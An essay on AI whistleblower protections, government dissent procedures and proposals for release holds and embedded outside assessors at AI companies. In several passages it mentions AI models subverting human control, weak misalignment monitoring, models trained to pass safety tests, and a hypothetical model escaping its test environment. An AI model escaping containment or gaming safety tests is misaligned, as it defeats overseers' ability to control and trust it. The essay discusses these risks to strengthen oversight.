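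In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. A motion to begin debate on the bill failed in the Senate in July by 50 votes to 46, MeriTalk reported. In mid-October there was still only a House version and a Senate committee version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, and the amendment had not become law.

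Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. The amendment to the defence bill does cover contractors. Another draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which could weaken existing protections. That draft also has whistleblower provisions, but if it displaced SB 53, directors might lose their quarterly reports.

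The European Union's AI Act extends the union's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. This protection is due to start on 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. A company or authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer later harms the person who reported, a court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when an earlier report brought no appropriate action.

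The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so staff can report a failure to do so as a breach. But the EU Whistleblower Directive takes effect through national laws, and it is uncertain how much those laws would help a researcher whose employer and workplace are in San Francisco.

### Whether these laws change behaviour

The best evidence comes from finance. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a programme under which people whose tips lead to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblowing by the programme with companies already exposed by similar state laws. They estimated that the programme reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. The true fall was probably larger if whistleblowing made detection more likely, because researchers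 can count only detected fraud.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found in a laboratory experiment that rewards made people more willing to report wrongdoing, without much weakening their other motives. Rewards may also attract weak tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 47 people that year.

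Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the fine works less well when fines are small. SB 53 offers no reward, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even a 30% share of that would be only $300,000. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

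Anti-retaliation law has a discouraging record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, and it has the same employee-friendly burden of proof as SB 53. Yet Moberly (2007) found that in the law's first three years, only 3.6% of employees who complained won at the initial government investigation, and 6.5% won on appeal. Many lost on technical grounds, such as missing a deadline or not being covered by the law. The figures leave out settlements, and some complaints were surely weak, but the results still suggest that SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee could matter more than its burden of proof.

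Financial support may help people speak up even when they expect to lose their jobs. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees made more workplace safety complaints when unemployment benefits rose. The finding is encouraging because it concerns safety, but those benefits would matter little to a researcher with millions in unvested shares. A rule protecting the shares would probably be a better equivalent for that researcher.

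### Dangers that break no law

Some of the most serious warnings about AI concern things that are still legal. A company may lawfully train a model that its own staff think they cannot control, as long as it keeps any promises it has published. The table applies the texts to four kinds of warning an employee might give a manager or official. No court has yet confirmed these readings.

| Warning | SB 53, safety staff | Section 1102.5, other California staff | Federal bill, if passed |
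|---|---|---|---|
| A large company is breaking its published safety framework | Protected | Protected | Only if there is also a substantial and specific danger or a breach of federal law |
| A lawful release could kill hundreds of people by helping someone make a biological weapon | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| A lawful release could seriously injure 20 people | Not protected | Not protected | Probably protected |
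| The whole industry is moving too fast | Probably not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In either case, child-safety concerns about a lawful product would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

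The federal bill's "substantial and specific" standard would close much of this gap. The US government has applied the same wording to its own employees for decades, and New York already applies it to private employers. An employee would still need a reasonable belief in an identifiable danger. Jacob Coxon's argument that AI companies are gambling with people's lives might be too general to qualify, but a memo about one model's failed containment test should be specific enough.

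A broader standard also has drawbacks. Courts would have to decide whether a forecast was reasonable, and some employees facing dismissal for poor work would file a safety complaint first. Requiring a breach of law gives judges a clearer test, but it leaves out the risks that lawmakers have not yet understood, which are unusually important in AI.

### The case for confidentiality rules

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run a copy without safeguards. Test results may show how a model helped to design a pathogen. Staff may also write franker risk assessments if they do not expect them to become public. And a company cannot let each employee decide which of its secrets matter.

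Concerns about trade secrets and security are reasons to limit who hears a warning, but not to keep it from officials who can protect the information. California's SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records and requires state officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing those reports. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not clearly protect someone whose warning involves no suspected violation.

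Promises not to criticise an employer are harder to defend than promises to keep its secrets, because they can also cover opinions and public facts. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, describes restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as discouraging staff from approaching the government. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn the public, but accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

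The companies' case is stronger when staff talk to journalists or private evaluators, who may have no legal duty to keep what they learn confidential. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement poses less risk, and may understand a technical warning much better than a state official. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who tells such an evaluator more than the company wanted.

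## Procedures that tie a warning to a decision

Laws such as California's SB 53 make it safer to give a warning, but they do not oblige directors to act on it. A company can create that obligation by agreeing in advance on rules for what happens when a warning arrives.

Each explanation for overseers' loyalty to executives suggests a different rule. If overseers are captured, someone the executives did not choose must decide. If they lack information, they need their own access to staff, records and outside testers. If their reputations are tied to an earlier decision, they need a trigger agreed before anyone has a stake in the dispute, such as "no release if this test fails", and a reviewer who did not make that decision. If directors stay silent, a duty to answer in writing helps, because directors who must approve an answer have to find out what their colleagues think. Some American government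 agencies have used parts of this approach for decades.

### Formal dissent in three government agencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has two procedures for dissent. Staff can refuse to concur with a draft document or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. A panel of three normally investigates the opinion and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal the decision to the agency's top staff official (Harrison, 2018, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*).

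The employee can also nominate one member of the panel, which is a modest protection against capture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes objections to letting a reactor run for up to 62 days with only one emergency diesel generator available. The panel had not been involved in the dispute, but the director of the reactor licensing office made the final decision, even though that office's work was in dispute.

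Few people use the procedure. Staff filed 28 differing professional opinions in the decade to 2014, and the agency decided 24 of them, according to NRC (2014). In a survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to file one. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that both procedures together now produce about ten cases a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions.

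The NRC's procedures have also been slow. A refusal to concur used to take 59 business days to resolve, and the agency did not always meet its 135-day target for a differing professional opinion. In March 2026 it cut the targets to 11–15 days for refusals to concur and 11–21 days for differing professional opinions. It now ranks each objection by its importance for safety and frees the reviewers from other work. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days. The NRC's executive director for operations told Nuclear News that reviews would be just as thorough, but two cases are too few to show that.

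Published figures on these procedures show how many objections were filed and how quickly they were handled, but not how often one changed a decision. The best-known cases suggest that outright reversals are uncommon. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand newly discovered earthquake risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected his case in 2014. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, spent much of the 1990s warning about cracks in steam generator tubes. In 2001 an advisory panel found merit in some of his points and the agency planned more research, but it kept the repair rules he had objected to.

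Senior managers and others Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a good reason, but an employee who believes a reactor is unsafe presumably wants more than an answer. Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly worried about how much staff time the procedures took. Some of the benefit may be hard to see, because a manager who expects a formal objection has a reason to settle the matter beforehand.

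NASA rebuilt its process for handling dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. During the flight, managers had called off engineers' request for pictures of the wing, which a piece of foam had hit at launch. NASA now separates the managers responsible for cost and schedule from a technical chain of engineers and safety officials. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it or formally dissent. If they dissent, the two sides jointly write down which facts they agree on and where they differ, then take the dispute up both chains, as far as the head of NASA if necessary. According to Harrison, staff can also submit a differing view anonymously or go to an ombudsman.

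In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might damage it. The administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway, partly because the crew could shelter at the space station if that happened. Discovery's safe return does not prove he was right, but he had made the decision himself, knowing their objections. In 2009 NASA postponed a launch by about a month to run tests because engineers could not rule out that a broken valve might rupture a fuel line. The engineers raised this concern in an ordinary prelaunch review, not a formal dissent, but it changed the decision.

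The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send policy objections to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who are supposed to acknowledge each one within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid retaliation. Diplomats have typically sent only a handful of messages a year.

The State Department's Dissent Channel has mainly recorded objections rather than changed decisions. In 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, and his colleagues protested at the US government's silence over killings by the Pakistani army. The policy did not change, and Blood lost his post. In 2017 about 1,000 officials signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary replied that they should "get with the program" or leave. In July 2021, 23 staff at the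 embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could fall quickly and urged the department to speed up its evacuation plans. The US government announced evacuation flights for Afghan allies the next day, but it had already been planning them, so the message probably had little effect on that decision.

NASA's process seems to have the most influence over decisions, though this judgement rests on a few famous cases. One likely reason is that a shuttle could not launch until officials had held a review and signed off, so they had to deal with any unresolved objection first. A Dissent Channel message or a differing professional opinion usually concerns a policy already in force, which continues while someone writes the reply. Even when the NRC is still drafting a document, the responsible manager can sign it before the review of an objection ends if there is a "compelling reason".

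An AI company would probably need firmer rules than these agencies to get the same result. Its researchers are easier to dismiss than civil servants, and delaying a release could lose it a quarter's revenue, a risk NASA did not face when it delayed a shuttle launch.

### What AI companies have now

OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report concerns anonymously, and both forbid retaliation. In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The two companies' policies cover who receives a report and how the company should treat the person who sent it. Neither company appears to have a public rule under which a staff report by itself pauses a release.

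OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can pause a release, and has asked for delays before. But it has to decide to use that power, so a warning has to reach and persuade its members in time. Once a preset trigger is met, by contrast, the release stops unless someone decides that it should continue.

Anthropic has moved away from such triggers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, because a threshold written two years ago may measure the wrong thing today. But flexibility also leaves the decision to people who by then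 have a launch to protect, and an earlier commitment would be most useful at that point.

Anthropic does still set itself thresholds, but a recent dispute shows how hard they can be to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had chosen as an early warning. If competent people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, it matters a great deal who decides.

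METR has checked Anthropic's work with several levels of access. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a "no", and that the survey was too small to show much. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. The review was useful because directors reading the original report could not easily have told that its sound conclusion rested on poor evidence.

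In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

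Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out newer terms that give six METR staff access close to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto what these staff publish but can still require some redactions.

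Those redactions can be extensive. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to protect confidential information that could help competitors go faster, which is a legitimate aim. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers how much was missing.

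At OpenAI, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. The pilots that OpenAI announced in November are narrower.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months. Limits on talking to staff and on publishing what they say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned | One training run in the first phase |
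| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks. No published results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

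The limits on conversation matter most for dissent. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance. An unlisted researcher worried about a failed test therefore cannot privately ask an assessor to examine it. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The confirmation rule keeps rumours out of a public report, but the restriction on private conversations is harder to justify, and it resembles Boeing's practice of routing its safety representatives through managers.

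Transluce's agreement contains the most promising term, under which its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take disputes over access directly to the committee. The committee will therefore get technical evidence that management has not edited. But the published terms neither require the committee to respond nor delay a release until it does.

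### A failed test nine days before a release

Suppose a company has published a rule against releasing any model that escapes from its test environment in more than one run in 200. Nine days before a release, a researcher runs the test 200 times and the model escapes three times. A model exactly at the limit would escape three or more times in about 8% of such tests, so the result is worrying but could be bad luck. The test software also has a known bug that might explain the escapes.

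The table shows what happens to her report under two procedures. In one, the report goes to the executive responsible for the launch. In the other, a failed test automatically puts the release on hold.

| Days before release | Report goes to the launch executive | Report triggers a hold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The researcher tells her manager, who tells the executive | She files the logs. The release goes on hold, and the executive, the board's safety committee and an outside assessor all receive the report |
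| 8 | The executive blames the bug and schedules a new test for after the launch | The executive sends the committee the same explanation in writing |
| 8 to 3 | Launch preparations continue | Testers who had no part in the original work fix the bug and run the test 1,000 times |
| 3 | The committee reads that 39 of 40 tests passed and one is "under review" | The committee, the executive and the researcher receive the result together |
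| 1 | A member asks about the last test, and the executive explains the bug | The committee gives a written answer: release, restrict or postpone |

In the first procedure, the executive settles the outcome on the second day by choosing which explanation to believe, a week before the committee appears to make the decision. The executive may sincerely think it was the bug. The committee member asks a good question, but only a new test could answer it. Nobody has run one, and there is no longer time to do so.

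In the second, the new test usually settles the matter. Suppose the company agreed beforehand to treat ten or more escapes in 1,000 runs as a failure. A model exactly at the limit would average five escapes and fail about 3% of the time. A model as bad as the first result suggested would average 15 and pass about 7% of the time. If the testers count four escapes, the launch goes ahead on the planned day and the executive was right about the bug. If they count 16, the committee can still approve the release, but it has to explain in writing why it is ignoring a limit it accepted in advance.

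The company chose the limit months earlier, when nobody was yet defending this particular model. Setting the trigger in advance therefore reduces reputational commitment, and leaves much to the committee's judgement on the last day only if the result is close to ten.

Without a new test, the committee will know no more at the end of the hold than it did at the start. The test also depends on the hold, because without one the result may arrive after the model is on sale. The written answer matters less when the result is clear, but if the committee overrules the result, the researcher can check the answer and a court can read it.

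No procedure of this kind can force a captured committee to oppose executives. The committee can still lift the hold for a bad reason and write a bland explanation. The people who choose the committee would then have to act, and at OpenAI those people are the board, which includes the chief executive.

A hold on public releases would also miss some of the worst risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The trigger should therefore also apply before a company gives a new model wide access to the company's internal systems. In Not For Private Gain's view, OpenAI's charity still controls decisions about how to test and supervise unreleased models. If that is right, the Safety and Security Committee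 could ask for such a rule without waiting for a new law. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the company's directors to adopt one.

### False alarms and deliberate delay

A hold that any employee could trigger for any reason would soon become unbearable. If 50 people each had an independent 2% chance of stopping a launch without good cause, about 64% of launches would face at least one needless hold. Executives would then have a fair argument for abolishing the system.

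Tying the hold to a failed test on an agreed list avoids most of this, because an opinion alone can't trigger it. But the list leaves out dangers that nobody thought to include, and those may be the most important. Warnings about unlisted dangers could go to the committee, which would quickly decide whether to impose a hold and give a written answer either way. The NRC lets anyone file an objection and then decides how much effort to spend on it, which seems a sensible model.

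In the example, a false alarm takes up some of the testers' time but causes no delay, since six days of testing fit into the nine available. The same report just before a launch would delay it by about a week. Executives therefore have a good reason to schedule tests early and to encourage staff to report failures at once. When the possible harm is many times the cost of a short delay, as in the earlier *H*/*C* calculation, even the cost of a week's delay is small by comparison.

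Someone who simply wants to stop a product has the opposite incentive, and might withhold a result until the last moment. The committee could check the dates in the test logs to see when the person first knew, but it should be slow to assume bad faith, because people also delay out of fear or because they want to be sure. A better defence is to let each hold expire after a fixed period unless the committee renews it, and to require new evidence for another hold on the same point. The NRC now checks whether it has already dealt with an issue before it starts a review. This saves effort, but could also lead it to dismiss a warning that someone has raised again because the first answer was poor.

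Executives could also avoid a hold by dropping a difficult test from the list, setting the limit so high that no model fails, or calling a failure a "technical error" that does not count. Changes to the list should therefore need the committee's approval and apply only to later models. If anyone disputes whether a failure counts, the hold should stay in place until someone outside the launch team has decided.

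Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the available tests. Staying within a preset limit could then give false reassurance. This is a strong argument against treating a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker one against stopping when a model fails, since a model that fails even an imperfect test should be examined further.

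### Leaks

More people hear about a problem under the second procedure, so details are more likely to reach a competitor or someone who wants to misuse the model. Outsiders may also infer a problem from the postponement of an announced launch. Companies can limit leaks by sending the full logs only to the testers and the committee and writing a shorter answer for everyone else. The researcher who filed the report should see the full answer, since she already knows the most serious details.

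A fixed list of recipients would also protect staff. Much of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals concerned what employees could tell outside evaluators, and Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set clear rules on this. If the evaluator is on the list, a researcher who sends them the results of a failed test is following the procedure, and nobody could justifiably call it a leak later.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal and sensible for a security hole. But delaying publication should not delay telling the committee, which needs to know about unfixed problems more than fixed ones.

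### Assessors who need the company's permission

METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although the companies supply computing power. The main pressure on METR and Transluce is therefore access rather than money. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details, so OpenAI will probably have seen how critical the first report is before it decides how much access to allow for the second. OpenAI also approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends.

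Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a workspace with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

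METR's published criticisms are some evidence against this view, since a timid assessor would be unlikely to have called its host's report "far from adequate". But they do not answer the point about authority, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it from releasing anything. Its criticisms so far have also come with the conclusion that the risk was low, so they do not show what would happen if an assessor concluded that the risk was high.

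Goodfire illustrates a different kind of dependence. Mowshowitz mentions a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it would still be awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible future buyer impartially.

The simplest improvement would be to take decisions about access away from the executives whose work is under review. OpenAI's safety committee could choose the assessors, give them fixed terms of about two years, and rule on disputed redactions. AI companies could also copy part of the Indian pollution experiment by paying assessors from a common fund and having an outside body assign them. There may be too few qualified assessors for this to work well at first, and some will have friends at every company they might inspect.
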